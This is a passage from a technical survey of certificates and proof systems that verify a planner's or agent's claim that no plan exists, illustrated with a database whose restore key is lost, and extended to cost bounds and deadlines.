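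The merged formula above fits all three forms. The clause live ∨ snap, which requires at least one copy of the records to exist, is allowed in 2-CNF but not in a Horn formula. If restoring also needed a spare disk, the clause ¬snap ∨ ¬key ∨ ¬disk would be allowed in a Horn formula but not in 2-CNF. If there were a third copy on tape, the first clause would become live ∨ snap ∨ tape, which is allowed in neither but has a small BDD.

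Eriksson compares what a checker can do quickly, meaning in polynomial time, with formulas in each form:

| Operation | BDD | Horn | 2-CNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluate in one state | fast | fast | fast |
| Test entailment between two formulas | fast | fast | fast |
| Join two formulas with "and" | fast | fast | fast |
| Join any number with "and" | can grow exponentially | fast | fast |
| Join two formulas with "or" | fast | not always possible | not always possible |
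| Negate | fast | not always possible | not always possible |

Checking an inductive certificate mainly uses the first three operations. The checker must also rename variables, which is fast for clause lists. For BDDs, renaming is fast only if it preserves the order of the variables in the graph, so the checker places each v′ directly after its v. With these precautions, checking takes polynomial time in all three forms.

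The differences come from how the forms are built. The checker joins clause lists with "and" by concatenating them. To test whether one clause list entails another, it assumes that each clause of the second list is false, one at a time, and looks for a contradiction. In a Horn formula, this only requires setting variables to true whenever a clause forces it. The checker negates a BDD by swapping its two end points. But joining two BDDs can produce a graph as large as the product of their sizes, so joining a long series of them can produce a graph too large to handle.

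The form also affects the certificate's length. The set of states in which an odd number of n variables are true has a BDD with 2n + 1 nodes, but a clause list for it needs exponentially many clauses. Planners often discover pairs of variables that are never true together. Each pair is one short clause, which is both Horn and 2-CNF, but the BDD for the whole list of pairs can be enormous. An agent may therefore have a correct argument but be unable to deliver it in the form that the overseer's checker reads.

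*Certifying Unsolvability using CNF Formulas* (Kruse, 2023) drops the restrictions and allows any list of clauses. Checking entailment is then no longer fast in the worst case, so Kruse turns each test into a formula that should have no solution and gives it to a SAT solver. These solvers often handle large formulas from practical problems well, and they can produce certificates of their own. However, the solver may run out of time on a valid certificate. Kruse also describes a version in which every test is easy, but it tests each state in the set separately, which loses the advantage of using formulas.

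### Certificates split into several sets

Sometimes no single formula of reasonable length describes a suitable closed set, but several short formulas together do. Eriksson and colleagues allow a certificate to be a family F of sets whose union or intersection is the closed set. They call the certificate disjunctive if it uses the union and conjunctive if it uses the intersection.

Splitting alone does not make checking fast. An action may lead from one set in F to states scattered over many others, and the checker would have to compare the result with the whole union. In general this has no polynomial-time method unless P = NP. Eriksson and colleagues therefore fix a number r and require that each test succeed using a group of at most r sets from F:

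| Condition | r-disjunctive certificate | r-conjunctive certificate |
|---|---|---|
| Current state | is in at least one set | is in every set |
| Goal states | are in none of the sets | are absent from the intersection of some group |
| For each set T in F and each action a | a leads from T only into the union of some group | a leads from the intersection of some group only into T |

These conditions imply the original three. In the disjunctive case, every state in the union belongs to some set T, and each action leads from T into a group that is part of the union. In the conjunctive case, a state in the intersection of all the sets is in the intersection of every group. Each action therefore leads from it into every T, and so back into the intersection.

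In the six-action database model, the two formulas ¬live and ¬key make a 1-conjunctive certificate for {snap}. The set ¬key is closed by itself, since no action supplies a key. The set ¬live is not closed, because applying *restore* in {snap, key} leads out of it. But *restore* is never applicable in ¬key, so the checker can use ¬key as the group when it tests ¬live. A person can therefore audit two claims separately, that nobody can get the key and that the data can't come back without it. Adding *escrow* makes the first claim false.

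A disjunctive certificate suits a planner that searches states and discards some as hopeless. In another Sokoban puzzle from the 2018 paper by Eriksson and colleagues, the box can move from its starting square only up or down, and either move leaves it permanently against a wall. One set contains all states with the box along the upper wall, and another contains all states with the box along the lower wall. Each remaining set contains a single state, with one set for every place the person can stand while the box is still on its starting square. Each step leads into only one of these sets, so r = 1 is enough.

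The r an agent needs can depend on how it divides the states. Suppose it splits ¬live ∧ ¬key into three parts: the states with *snap*, those without *snap* but with *svc*, and those with neither. From the first part, *drop* leads to some states in the second part and some in the third. The certificate is therefore 2-disjunctive but not 1-disjunctive, although the three parts together form the same closed set as before.

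Limiting groups to at most r sets keeps checking time polynomial because it limits how many groups the checker may have to try. A family of 100 sets has 5,050 groups of one or two sets, but more than 10³⁰ groups in total. For a fixed r, the number of groups grows at most like the number of sets to the power r, and combining the sets in one group also takes polynomial time. Checking time rises quickly as r increases. If the agent also named the right group for each test, the checker would not have to search for it.

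Conjunctive certificates help most with BDDs. The long list of forbidden pairs can be too large for one BDD, so it is represented as a family of tiny BDDs, one for each pair. Eriksson and colleagues state that this family is 1-conjunctive. Horn and 2-CNF formulas don't need conjunctive certificates, because a checker can merge their clause lists.

For disjunctive certificates, the 2017 paper allowed Horn and 2-CNF formulas only with r = 1, because neither form can always express an "or" of two formulas. Eriksson later extended the result to any fixed r. The checker forms every combination of one clause from each list in a group, joins the clauses in each combination with "or", and tests each resulting clause. With m clauses per list, there are up to mʳ combinations, which is polynomial for fixed r.

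All the sets in a split certificate must still use the same representation. This is a problem when an agent has two arguments, one that is short only as a BDD and one that is short only as a list of clauses. If an action leads from a set in one form to a set in the other, the checker has to compare the two forms directly. The operations Eriksson analyses give a fast test of whether a BDD entails a Horn or 2-CNF formula, but not of whether such a formula entails a BDD. Rewriting one argument in the other's form may make it exponentially longer.

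Nicodemus points out that this limits the generality of the format, because the methods planners use to recognise hopeless states sometimes need different representations. Even with a common representation, when a planner combines several methods, each may supply only part of the reason why no plan exists, and Eriksson notes that it is not straightforward to build one closed set from the parts. Eriksson and colleagues developed a second format for such cases, in which a proof collects facts about dead states one at a time.

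## Proofs that chain facts about dead states

Planners usually rule out dead states in steps, and Eriksson and colleagues point out in their tutorial that later steps can build on earlier ones. In *A Proof System for Unsolvable Planning Tasks*, Eriksson, Röger and Helmert (2018) let the planner write these steps separately, as a proof with numbered lines. Eriksson revised the rules in the 2019 thesis, and Nicodemus restates the revised version, which is used here.

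Most lines of the proof are about dead states. A state is dead if no plan passes through it, where a plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the task's starting state I to a goal state. A set is dead if all its states are dead. An unrecoverable state is dead because no sequence of actions leads from it to a goal state. But a state is also dead if no sequence leads to it from I, even if it is one step from a goal state, so overseers could mistake a proof that a state is dead for a proof that it is unrecoverable.

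### Lines to test and lines to match

Each line of the proof is either a basic statement or the result of a derivation rule. A basic statement is specific to the task and always has the form "one set lies inside another". The checker tests it against the task, using entailment tests like those for closed sets.

Eriksson allows five forms of basic statement. In the simplest, an intersection of sets lies inside a union of sets. The second form also includes, on the left side, the states that some actions reach from a set, and the third instead includes the states from which those actions reach the set. Limiting the number of sets in these three forms to a fixed r keeps the tests fast. The fourth form compares two sets in different representations, and the fifth compares two sets of actions.

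A derivation rule holds for every task, so the checker only has to compare text and doesn't examine what the sets contain. If a rule requires the line "S₄ ∩ S₆ is dead" and the proof has "S₆ ∩ S₄ is dead" instead, the checker rejects the step, although the two sets are the same. This strictness keeps the checker simple, but the planner must add extra lines to the proof whenever it has to rearrange an expression.

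In the rules below, S[A] is the set of states reachable from S in one action, and [A]S is the set of states from which S is reachable in one action. Sᶜ is the set of states outside S, and Goal is the set of goal states.

| Rule | Lines the proof must already contain | Line it may add |
|---|---|---|
| Empty set | none | ∅ is dead |
| Union | S is dead; S′ is dead | S ∪ S′ is dead |
| Subset | S′ is dead; S ⊆ S′ | S is dead |
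| Progression, goal | S[A] ⊆ S ∪ S′; S′ is dead; S ∩ Goal is dead | S is dead |
| Progression, start | S[A] ⊆ S ∪ S′; S′ is dead; {I} ⊆ S | Sᶜ is dead |
| Regression, goal | [A]S ⊆ S ∪ S′; S′ is dead; Sᶜ ∩ Goal is dead | Sᶜ is dead |
| Regression, start | [A]S ⊆ S ∪ S′; S′ is dead; {I} ⊆ Sᶜ | S is dead |
| Conclusion, start | {I} is dead | no plan exists |
| Conclusion, goal | Goal is dead | no plan exists |

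Fourteen more rules cover routine facts about sets and actions. For example, if S ⊆ S′ and S′ ⊆ S″, then S ⊆ S″. Some of these rules let a proof handle different actions separately and then combine the results. The 2018 version always handled all actions together, which made it hard to convert split certificates into proofs.

### Why the progression rule is sound

The goal version of the progression rule relaxes the requirement that the set S be closed by allowing transitions out of S, provided they lead only to dead states. Eriksson and colleagues prove the rule by following a plan.

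Suppose the three required lines are true and some plan passes through a state t in S. If t is not the plan's last state, the next state u is in S ∪ S′. Since u lies on a plan, it is not dead, so it cannot be in S′ and must be in S. The same reasoning applies to each later state, so the plan stays in S until it ends. Its last state is a goal state and therefore belongs to S ∩ Goal, which is dead. This contradicts the fact that no state on a plan is dead, so no plan passes through S.

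In the start version, S contains I. Every plan therefore begins in S and, by the same reasoning, never leaves it, so all states outside S are dead. With the two regression rules, we trace a plan backwards instead.

### The lost key, line by line

In the six-action model of the database with the lost key, the starting state I is {snap}. Let K be the closed set from before, the states that satisfy ¬live ∧ ¬key. The full proof has eight lines:

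| Line | Claim | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ∅ is dead | empty set rule |
| 2 | K ∩ Goal ⊆ ∅ | the checker tests it |
| 3 | K ∩ Goal is dead | subset rule, lines 1 and 2 |
| 4 | K[A] ⊆ K ∪ ∅ | the checker tests it |
| 5 | K is dead | progression rule (goal), lines 4, 1 and 3 |
| 6 | {I} ⊆ K | the checker tests it |
| 7 | {I} is dead | subset rule, lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | no recovery plan exists | conclusion rule (start), line 7 |

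Lines 2, 4 and 6 are the three conditions for an inductive certificate, and the other lines connect them. Line 4 includes "∪ ∅" because the progression rule requires a union and the checker compares text. A planner can turn any inductive certificate into such a proof in linear time, so every unrecoverable state has a proof. Nicodemus confirmed this in Lean 4, along with the soundness of every rule.

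A longer proof is useful when different actions lead to different dead ends. Suppose the company suspects a leak, and a security lock blocks *restore* until someone either replaces the key or deletes the snapshot. A fifth variable, *clear*, means the lock is off. *Restore* now needs *clear*, and both *rotate* and *drop* add it. The current state is {snap, key}, so the company has everything it needs for a restore except *clear*, which it can get only by giving up the key or the snapshot.

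The proof uses two more sets. N contains the states that satisfy ¬live ∧ ¬snap, and E contains those that satisfy ¬live ∧ ¬clear. K and N are closed, but E is not. Lines 1 to 5 are the same as before, although the checker has to test them against the new actions. The proof then continues:

| Line | Claim | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | N ∩ Goal ⊆ ∅ | the checker tests it |
| 7 | N ∩ Goal is dead | subset rule, lines 1 and 6 |
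| 8 | N[A] ⊆ N ∪ ∅ | the checker tests it |
| 9 | N is dead | progression rule (goal), lines 8, 1 and 7 |
| 10 | K ∪ N is dead | union rule, lines 5 and 9 |
| 11 | E ∩ Goal ⊆ ∅ | the checker tests it |
| 12 | E ∩ Goal is dead | subset rule, lines 1 and 11 |
| 13 | E[A] ⊆ E ∪ (K ∪ N) | the checker tests it |
| 14 | E is dead | progression rule (goal), lines 13, 10 and 12 |
| 15 | {I} ⊆ E | the checker tests it |
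| 16 | {I} is dead | subset rule, lines 14 and 15 |
| 17 | no recovery plan exists | conclusion rule (start), line 16 |

Line 13 holds because only two actions are ever applicable in E: *rotate* leads into K and *drop* leads into N. Neither K nor N contains all the states that both actions lead to, so the proof needs the union rule.

All the formulas in this proof are in 2-CNF, but no single 2-CNF formula could serve as the closed set. It would have to cover {snap, key} and the two states reachable from it in one step, {snap, clear} and {key, clear}. When three states satisfy a 2-CNF formula, so does the state that gives each variable the value it has in at least two of them. The formula would therefore also cover {snap, key, clear}, from which *restore* works. A split certificate made of E, K and N would also succeed here, because all three sets have the same form.

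### Combining different representations

Unlike split certificates, proofs can combine arguments that need different forms. Eriksson and colleagues describe a planner that recognises hopeless states in two ways. One method, merge-and-shrink, groups states into a smaller abstract task, and its arguments need BDDs. The other, h², tracks which pairs of variables can become true together, and its arguments need clause lists. The researchers' earlier format could certify a search that used either method alone, but not one that used both.

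In the new format, each method proves its own sets dead in its own representation. For each state that the planner discarded, the proof then introduces a set containing just that state, written out in full. The checker tests whether the state belongs to the relevant dead set, which is fast in any of the representations. In the second part of the tutorial, Eriksson and colleagues then join the one-state sets with the union rule, which works because these sets all have the same representation. They apply the progression rule to the states that the planner explored, because every action from an explored state leads to another explored state or a discarded one.

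This detour avoids the slow comparison between whole clause lists and BDDs, but it adds lines to the proof for every discarded state. In the 2018 tests, a planner using both methods identified 204 of 697 unsolvable tasks as unsolvable. It produced proofs for 199 of these, and the checker confirmed 195.

### Finding the faulty line

When a proof fails, the checker can report which lines failed. Suppose the overseer adds *escrow*, the action that supplies the host's spare key, to the original lost-key model. Line 4 of the eight-line proof is then false, because *escrow* leads out of K. Lines 5, 7 and 8 depend on line 4, so they are no longer proved, but the other four lines remain valid. The overseer can see that the disagreement is about whether anyone can get the key back.

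When Eriksson and colleagues first had Steinmetz and Hoffmann's planner write proofs, the checker rejected those from two families of tasks. The verdicts were not false, but the proofs had a gap. The program used a stronger method than its paper described, one that also took into account pairs of variables that are never true together. Once the proofs included these pairs, the problem went away.

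A proof file is plain text, apart from any BDDs, which are in separate files. In the format read by Helve, Eriksson's checker (in which Nicodemus later found a bug), lines beginning with *e* define state sets, lines beginning with *a* define action sets, and lines beginning with *k* record what the proof has established. Part of the eight-line proof would look like this:

| Line in the file | Meaning |
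|---|---|
| `e 0 c e` | State set 0 is the empty set. |
| `a 0 a` | Action set 0 contains all actions. |
| `e 3 h p cnf 4 2 -1 0 -3 0` | State set 3 is K, as a Horn formula: not variable 1 (*live*), and not variable 3 (*key*). |
| `e 4 p 3 0` | State set 4 contains the states that action set 0 reaches from state set 3. |
| `e 5 u 3 0` | State set 5 is the union of state sets 3 and 0. |
| `k 0 d 0 ed` | Fact 0: state set 0 is dead, by the empty set rule. |
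| `k 1 s 4 5 b2` | Fact 1: state set 4 lies inside state set 5, a basic statement to test. |
| `k 4 d 3 pg 1 0 3` | Fact 4: state set 3 is dead, by the progression rule (goal) from facts 1, 0 and 3. |

Nicodemus's own checker, still unfinished, requires every fact to rely only on facts with lower numbers. Without a rule like this, a proof could use "K is dead" to establish that K is dead. The checker also checks for a line concluding that no plan exists, because a file can be correct in every line and still stop before reaching that conclusion.

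### When "dead" does not mean unrecoverable

Suppose someone wrote the original six-action model before the incident, with the healthy state {live, key, svc} as its starting state. The agent takes a snapshot. A disk then fails and destroys the records, but the service keeps running, so the real state is {snap, key, svc}. A single *restore* reaches the goal state {live, snap, key, svc}.

A correct proof can nevertheless show that {snap, key, svc} is dead. Let S be the set of states that satisfy live ∨ ¬svc, meaning that the service runs only if the records exist. The healthy starting state is in S. No action leads out of S, because *start* requires the records, and *wipe*, the only action that removes them, also stops the service. By the start version of the progression rule, every state outside S is dead, including the real state, {snap, key, svc}. The model doesn't include disk failure,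 so no sequence of actions in it leads from the healthy state to the real one.

An overseer therefore has to enter the current state as the starting state and accept only the final conclusion that no plan exists. With {snap, key, svc} as I, the false alarm disappears, because S no longer contains I and the rule does not apply. The two meanings of "dead" always agree for I, because every plan starts there. This holds only if the states a plan passes through include its first state. The formal definition in Eriksson's thesis starts counting only after the first action, which would allow I to be dead even though a plan exists. Nicodemus noticed this and corrected the definition.

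Forbidding every argument from unreachability would be too strict, because planners rely on such arguments. Eriksson and colleagues describe a preprocessing method by Alcázar and Torralba that alternates between forward and backward passes, each using the results of the previous one. Forward passes find pairs of facts that cannot hold together in any state reachable from state I, and backward passes find pairs that, if both hold, make the goal unreachable. If I is the current state, the conclusion is sound regardless of which passes its parts came from.

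An overseer needs to take more care when reusing lines from an old proof in a new incident. A line still holds when the starting state changes if neither it nor any line it depends on mentions I. Such a line holds for any starting state, including each state in the dead set, so every state in that set is unrecoverable. Lines 1 to 14 of the proof about the security lock meet this condition.

### Adding SAT proofs

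The basic statements so far need representations that the checker can compare quickly. Eriksson and Helmert (2020), in *Certified Unsolvability for SAT Planning with Property Directed Reachability*, added statements about sets given by arbitrary lists of clauses. Each comes with certificates from a SAT solver. To show that the states satisfying φ all satisfy ψ, the planner supplies, for each clause γ of ψ, a certificate that

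φ ∧ ¬γ

has no solution. To show that actions lead from φ only into ψ, the planner does the same for φ ∧ τ ∧ ¬γ′, where τ describes all the possible steps and γ′ is the clause applied to the state after a step. Kruse's later checker runs a SAT solver on each test, whereas here the checker only has to replay certificates, in time polynomial in their length.

Eriksson and Helmert designed the extension for property directed reachability (PDR), a method for analysing transition systems. Suda adapted PDR to planning. PDR keeps a series of layers, each a list of clauses. Every state that can reach the goal in at most i steps satisfies layer i, and other states may satisfy it too. Layer 0 is the goal itself, and the other layers start empty, so all states initially satisfy them.

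In the original lost-key example, PDR first checks whether one action leads from {snap} to layer 0. None does, so PDR looks for a reason that also applies to other states. One possible reason is ¬live ∧ ¬key, since no state that lacks both the records and the key is one step from the goal. PDR adds the negation, live ∨ key, to layer 1. It then checks whether one action leads from {snap} to layer 1. None does, for the same reason, so layer 2 gets the same clause. Layers 1 and 2 are now identical, so going back further from the goal will add nothing, and PDR stops.

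The final layer L, the states that satisfy live ∨ key, is Kᶜ. It contains every goal state but not {snap}, and no action leads into it from outside. L is therefore dead by the start version of the regression rule. Goal is then dead by the subset rule, so no plan exists. The goal states are dead in the second sense, because no sequence of actions reaches them from {snap}.

For plain STRIPS tasks, PDR's clauses contain no negated variables, and the original proof system can handle them with one more representation. The SAT certificates are needed when an action or goal can require a variable to be false. This SAT extension has a proof of correctness, but Eriksson and Helmert tested only a version that uses no SAT solver. That version found 388 of 704 tasks unsolvable and produced proofs for 384 of them, and the checker confirmed 382.

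The extension also assumes that τ describes the actions correctly, so it would not catch a translation error like Madagascar's. Eriksson and Helmert suggest that a certificate could one day include an argument that the translation is correct. Planners like Madagascar, which search for plans up to a maximum length, would also need a certified bound on how long the shortest plan could be and a proof that the search covered every length up to that bound.

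Some common shortcuts are hard to justify in the proof system because they discard states without showing that those states are dead. If a database has two interchangeable backups, a planner may try only the first, since any plan using the second has a counterpart using the first. The proof system has no rule for this inference, so the proof must repeat the whole argument for the second backup.

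## Proof logs for claims with a budget or a deadline

The certificates described so far rule out recovery at any price and over any length of time. An overseer often needs to rule out only recovery within a budget or by a deadline. A recovery that takes a week doesn't help a company that must be running again by tonight. Once the database model includes *escrow*, the action that supplies the host's spare key, no certificate can show that the database is lost, but one could still show that getting it back costs more than the company can pay.

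### Proof logs from SAT solvers

SAT solvers have the longest-established proof logs. A SAT solver receives a list of clauses. As it searches, it derives further clauses and writes them to the log. If no assignment satisfies the original list, the log ends with the empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. Take these four clauses:

x ∨ y,  x ∨ ¬y,  ¬x ∨ z,  ¬x ∨ ¬z

A complete log has two lines, the clause x and then the empty clause. To check the first line, the checker assumes ¬x. The first clause then forces y to be true and the second forces it to be false, so x must hold. With x added to the list, the last two clauses force z to be both true and false, and the checker accepts the empty clause. This test, reverse unit propagation, is fast because the checker follows forced values without guessing.

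DRAT, the usual format, also lets the solver record which clauses it has deleted, so that the checker can drop them too. The solver can add certain clauses that do not follow from the earlier ones, provided that they cannot make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. LRAT adds to each line an ordered list of the earlier clauses that the checker should use, so the checker does not have to search for them. Formally verified checkers exist for such logs.

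### What a bounded search leaves open

A SAT log proves that a formula has no solution, and in planning the formula usually covers only plans up to a fixed number of steps. For the database model with *escrow*, starting from {snap} with a limit of two steps, the formula has a copy of each variable for each moment. svc₀ describes the service at the start, svc₁ after one step and svc₂ after two.

The goal requires svc₂. Only *start* turns the service on, and it requires the live records, so the records must be back after one step. Only *restore* can bring them back, and it requires the key, which is missing at the start. The checker can find this contradiction by following forced values, so the whole log is one line, the empty clause. The log is a valid proof that the database can't be recovered in two steps or fewer, but *escrow, restore, start* recovers it in three.

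Unlike in the Madagascar case, the formula here is correct, and so is the log. The overseer would make a mistake only by reading "no plan of at most two steps" as "no plan".

An agent could rule out plans of any length by raising the step limit far enough. A shortest plan never visits the same state twice, so a task with four binary variables, and therefore 16 states, has a plan of at most 15 steps if it has any plan. With 300 variables, the same argument gives a limit of about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps, and the formula would need a copy of the variables for each step. A much lower limit may be enough for a particular task, but the agent would need a separate proof that it is.

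SAT proof logs work well when the limit is part of the claim. *The Refutation Gap* (Pandey, 2026) uses them to confirm that certain circuits are as small as possible. If the smallest known circuit has m gates, the formula describes a circuit with m − 1 gates, and a proof that the formula has no solution shows that m is the minimum. Of 121 such results that had depended on a solver's unchecked answer, a separate checker accepted DRAT logs for 111, and a simple counting argument confirmed the other 10.

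Some certificates failed at first for reasons unrelated to the claims. The checker rejected logs that the solver CaDiCaL produced through a common Python interface, so Pandey switched to another solver. Four other results seemed impossible to certify until an audit showed that a time limit had cut off the check. All four passed without the limit.

An overseer rarely cares about the number of steps, since typing a command and waiting a week for a disk each count as one step.

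### Closed sets of states and costs

*Lower-bound certificates*, which *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* introduced in 2025, prove that no plan costs less than a chosen bound B. Each action a has a cost, cost(a), which is a whole number and never negative. The agent supplies an invariant φ, a condition on pairs ⟨s, c⟩, where s is a state and c is the total spent on the way to it. It must also prove three lemmas:

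| Lemma | What the agent has to prove |
|---|---|
| Initial state | φ holds for the starting state with cost 0. |
| Inductivity | If φ holds for ⟨s, c⟩ and a is applicable in s, then φ holds for ⟨s[a], c + cost(a)⟩. |
| Goal | If φ holds for ⟨s, c⟩ and s is a goal state, then c ≥ B. |

These correspond to the three conditions for a closed set of states, and the format is sound for the same reason. If a plan used less than B, the invariant would hold at every step, including the last, but the goal lemma rules that out.

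The inductivity lemma only has to cover steps that keep the total below B, since a plan cheaper than B contains no others.

Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025) point out in the slides for their conference talk, *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Planning*, that an invariant exists whenever the claim is true. As with closed sets, the set of everything reachable always works, but a larger set may be shorter to describe.

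### The price of the lost key

Suppose the host charges 50 for the spare key, *restore* costs 10, *start* costs 1, and the other actions are free. The starting state is {snap} and the goal is {live, svc}. The agent claims that no recovery costs less than 61 and submits this invariant:

- If *key* is true, then c ≥ 50.
- If *live* is true, then c ≥ 60.
- If *svc* is true, then c ≥ 61.

In {snap} all three variables are false, so the invariant holds at cost 0. Every goal state contains *svc*, so its cost is at least 61. This proves the first and last lemmas.

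For inductivity, the total never falls, so a variable that was already true before an action still meets its condition afterwards. Only a variable that an action makes true can cause trouble:

| Action | Cost | Adds | Why the invariant still holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| snapshot | 0 | snap | The invariant has no condition on *snap*. |
| restore | 10 | live | It needs *key*, so c ≥ 50 before and c ≥ 60 after. |
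| start | 1 | svc | It needs *live*, so c ≥ 60 before and c ≥ 61 after. |
| wipe | 0 | nothing | No variable becomes true. |
| rotate | 0 | nothing | No variable becomes true. |
| drop | 0 | nothing | No variable becomes true. |
| escrow | 50 | key | c ≥ 0 before, so c ≥ 50 after. |

The claim is therefore correct, and a company with a budget of 60 cannot recover the database. The bound cannot be any higher, because *escrow, restore, start* costs exactly 61. If the agent claimed 62 and changed the last condition to c ≥ 62, the test for *start* would fail, because *start* turns on the service at a total cost of 61 from {live, snap, key} at cost 60, which satisfies the invariant.

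The same certificate also gives bounds for later states. Once the company has paid 50 for the key, the pair ⟨{snap, key}, 50⟩ satisfies the invariant, so the rest of the recovery costs at least 11.

The model must not overstate prices, for the same reason that it must not omit recovery actions. If the host would give a regular customer the key for free, the database is recoverable for 11, and a valid certificate for 61 supports a false report.

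A planner can compute the numbers in this invariant with h^max, a common estimate of the cost of reaching a goal. H^max ignores delete effects and assumes that making several variables true costs only as much as the most expensive of them. *Key* costs 50. *Live* costs 60, which is 10 plus the larger of 0 for *snap* and 50 for *key*. *Svc* costs 1 more, or 61. *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning* describes how to turn such values into an invariant and its proofs, and doing so for this example gives exactly the three conditions above.

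The h^max bound can be too low. Suppose *restore* also needs a spare disk, and a new action supplies one for 40. The cheapest recovery now costs 50 + 40 + 10 + 1 = 101, but h^max still gives 61 because it counts only the key. A better invariant counts both purchases:

c ≥ 50·key + 40·disk

Here a true variable counts as 1 and a false one as 0. *Restore* needs both variables to be true, so the total is at least 90 before it and at least 100 after it. The agent can then raise the conditions on *live* and *svc* to 100 and 101, and the certificate proves the exact price.

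### Constraints that can add

The last formula is a pseudo-Boolean constraint. In general, such a constraint has the form

a₁ℓ₁ + a₂ℓ₂ + … + aₙℓₙ ≥ A

where the weights and the threshold A are whole numbers, and each ℓ is a true-or-false variable or its negation, with ¬x counting as 1 − x. A clause is the special case in which every weight and the threshold are 1. The total cost is stored in binary, so that c stands for c₀ + 2c₁ + 4c₂ and so on.

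The proofs use a method known as cutting planes. The solver may add two constraints, multiply one by a whole number, or divide one by a whole number and round up. It may also reduce any weight that exceeds the threshold to the threshold itself. Rounding is sound because the variables take only the values 0 and 1. For example, suppose that of three disks x, y and z, no two can be in use at once:

¬x + ¬y ≥ 1,  ¬y + ¬z ≥ 1,  ¬x + ¬z ≥ 1

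Adding the three constraints gives 2¬x + 2¬y + 2¬z ≥ 3. Dividing by 2 and rounding up gives ¬x + ¬y + ¬z ≥ 2, so at least two disks are idle.

A proof can also use reverse unit propagation, as in SAT logs, and introduce new variables as abbreviations. For example, if a new variable r₅₀ is 1 exactly when c ≥ 50, the first condition of the database invariant becomes ¬key + r₅₀ ≥ 1.

The test for *start* shows the advantage over clauses. If c′ is the total after the action, the checker can add c ≥ 60 and c′ − c = 1 to get c′ ≥ 61. A proof made only of clauses would have to work through the binary digits and their carries.

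The inductivity lemma needs only two copies of the variables, one for before an action and one for after it, however long the plans are. Dold and colleagues compare this to a SAT formula with a limit of one step. A large bound B is therefore easy to write down, since doubling it adds only about one binary digit.

This also makes it possible to prove the unlimited claim. In the original priced example, which has four variables, any solvable version of the task has a plan of at most 15 steps, and no action costs more than 50. Such a plan costs at most 750, so a certificate for B = 751 would prove that no recovery exists at any price. With 300 variables, the bound has about 306 binary digits. A number of that size is easy to handle, but a short invariant may still be hard to find or may not exist. Giving every action a cost of 1 turns the certificate into a proof about the number of steps.

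### From the paper to working software

Nobody appears to have published a planner that writes these certificates. Dold, Schindler and colleagues (2024) presented an early version in *Verifying Unsolvability in Classical Planning with VeriPB* and listed two next steps: a program that translates planning tasks into constraints, and proof logging for a simple search. The 2025 paper includes a calculation that logging would slow A*, a standard search algorithm, by at most a constant factor, but no experiments. The publication list in the University of Basel's *Simon Dold* includes a 2026 paper on certified graph colouring but none on an implementation for planning.

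In *Formalization of Lower-Bound Certificates for Optimal Classical Planning*, Traytel (2026) proved in Isabelle/HOL that the format is sound for every finite B and that a completed A* search yields a valid certificate. According to *Lower Bound Certificates Planning*, the work's page in an online archive of formal proofs, AI models did most of the writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash formalized the material up to the soundness theorem under Traytel's guidance, and Claude Fable 5 formalized the rest with little intervention.

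Traytel used a more permissive version of reverse unit propagation that accepts any logically implied constraint. The soundness result still holds for real checkers, because they accept fewer constraints. The formalization does not cover proof length, so it cannot confirm the estimate of a constant slowdown.

*Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB* (Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues, 2026) describes the existing general-purpose checker, VeriPB, and its formally verified backend. Using it for planning would still require a planner that writes the proofs and a reliable translator. The overseer would have to trust the translator, since a mistake in it could repeat the Madagascar failure.

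### Deadlines and overlapping actions

If actions happen one after another, minutes can replace money. Suppose the host takes 50 minutes to supply the key, *restore* takes 10 and *start* takes 1. The invariant from the priced example then proves that no recovery takes less than 61 minutes.

Adding up durations fails when actions can overlap. If the company also needs a disk that takes 40 minutes to arrive, it can wait for the disk and the key at the same time, so recovery still takes 61 minutes, not 101. A certificate that adds the durations would support a false report that a 90-minute deadline is impossible to meet.

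In temporal planning, actions can overlap. Each action has a duration, preconditions and effects at its start and end, and sometimes conditions that must hold throughout. Wang and Abdulaziz give the example of someone mending fuses in a dark cellar by the light of a match. The match burns for five seconds, each fuse takes two seconds to mend, and the person has only one free hand. Mending three fuses would take six seconds, so the task has no solution.

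The match works as a deadline, and an overseer could model an incident the same way, with an action *window* that lasts 60 minutes and can happen only once. Every recovery action would have to take place entirely within it. The 61-minute recovery does not fit, so a proof that this task has no plan would prove that the company will miss the deadline.

Wang and Abdulaziz translate the task into timed automata, for which certifying tools already exist, instead of designing a new certificate for temporal plans. A timed automaton is a diagram of locations and transitions, with clocks that all run at the same speed. A transition can require a clock to show a certain value, and can reset clocks to zero.

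Each action becomes one automaton, which moves from inactive through starting, running and ending, and back to inactive. Its two clocks measure the time since the action last started and last ended. They are used to enforce the action's duration and keep it from coinciding with actions that interfere with it. For each true-or-false variable, a counter records how many running actions need it to be true, and no transition may make the variable false while the counter is above zero. Another automaton sets up the starting state, and can enter its goal location only when the goal holds and no action is running.

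The software then works in four stages:

1. An unverified program expands the task's general descriptions into a list of specific actions.
2. A formally verified program translates the result into timed automata.
3. An unverified model checker, TChecker, searches for a way to reach the goal location. If there is none, it produces a certificate.
4. A formally verified checker tests the certificate against the automata.

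The certificate again describes a closed set, but each entry covers a whole range of clock values, since the clocks can take infinitely many.

Wang and Abdulaziz proved in Isabelle/HOL that every valid plan has a matching run of the automata that reaches the goal location, so if no such run exists, there is no plan. However, a run can exist without a valid plan, because the automata test conditions on numerical quantities only when an action starts and ends, and a plan might break a condition in between. Like the errors of a model with overly generous actions, this kind of error can make an overseer miss an unrecoverable situation, but it can't make a recoverable one look unrecoverable.

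A riskier simplification is that no action may overlap with another run of itself. Without this rule, one common version of temporal planning is undecidable, meaning no program can answer every case. If two engineers can copy files at the same time, the overseer has to list each engineer's copying as a separate action. Otherwise the proof might not cover a recovery that requires both to work at once.

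### Results on tasks with deadlines and batteries

Wang and Abdulaziz tested their software on 397 unsolvable tasks, with limits of 30 minutes and 48 GiB of memory for each. It certified 75 of them. It ran out of time on 176 and out of memory on 135, and gave no verdict on the other 11. They also ran the planners OPTIC and TAMER and the model checkers UPPAAL and nuXmv, whose answers came without a verified check:

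| Family of tasks | Tasks | Certified | UPPAAL | OPTIC | TAMER | nuXmv |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MatchCellar (fuses and matches) | 9 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
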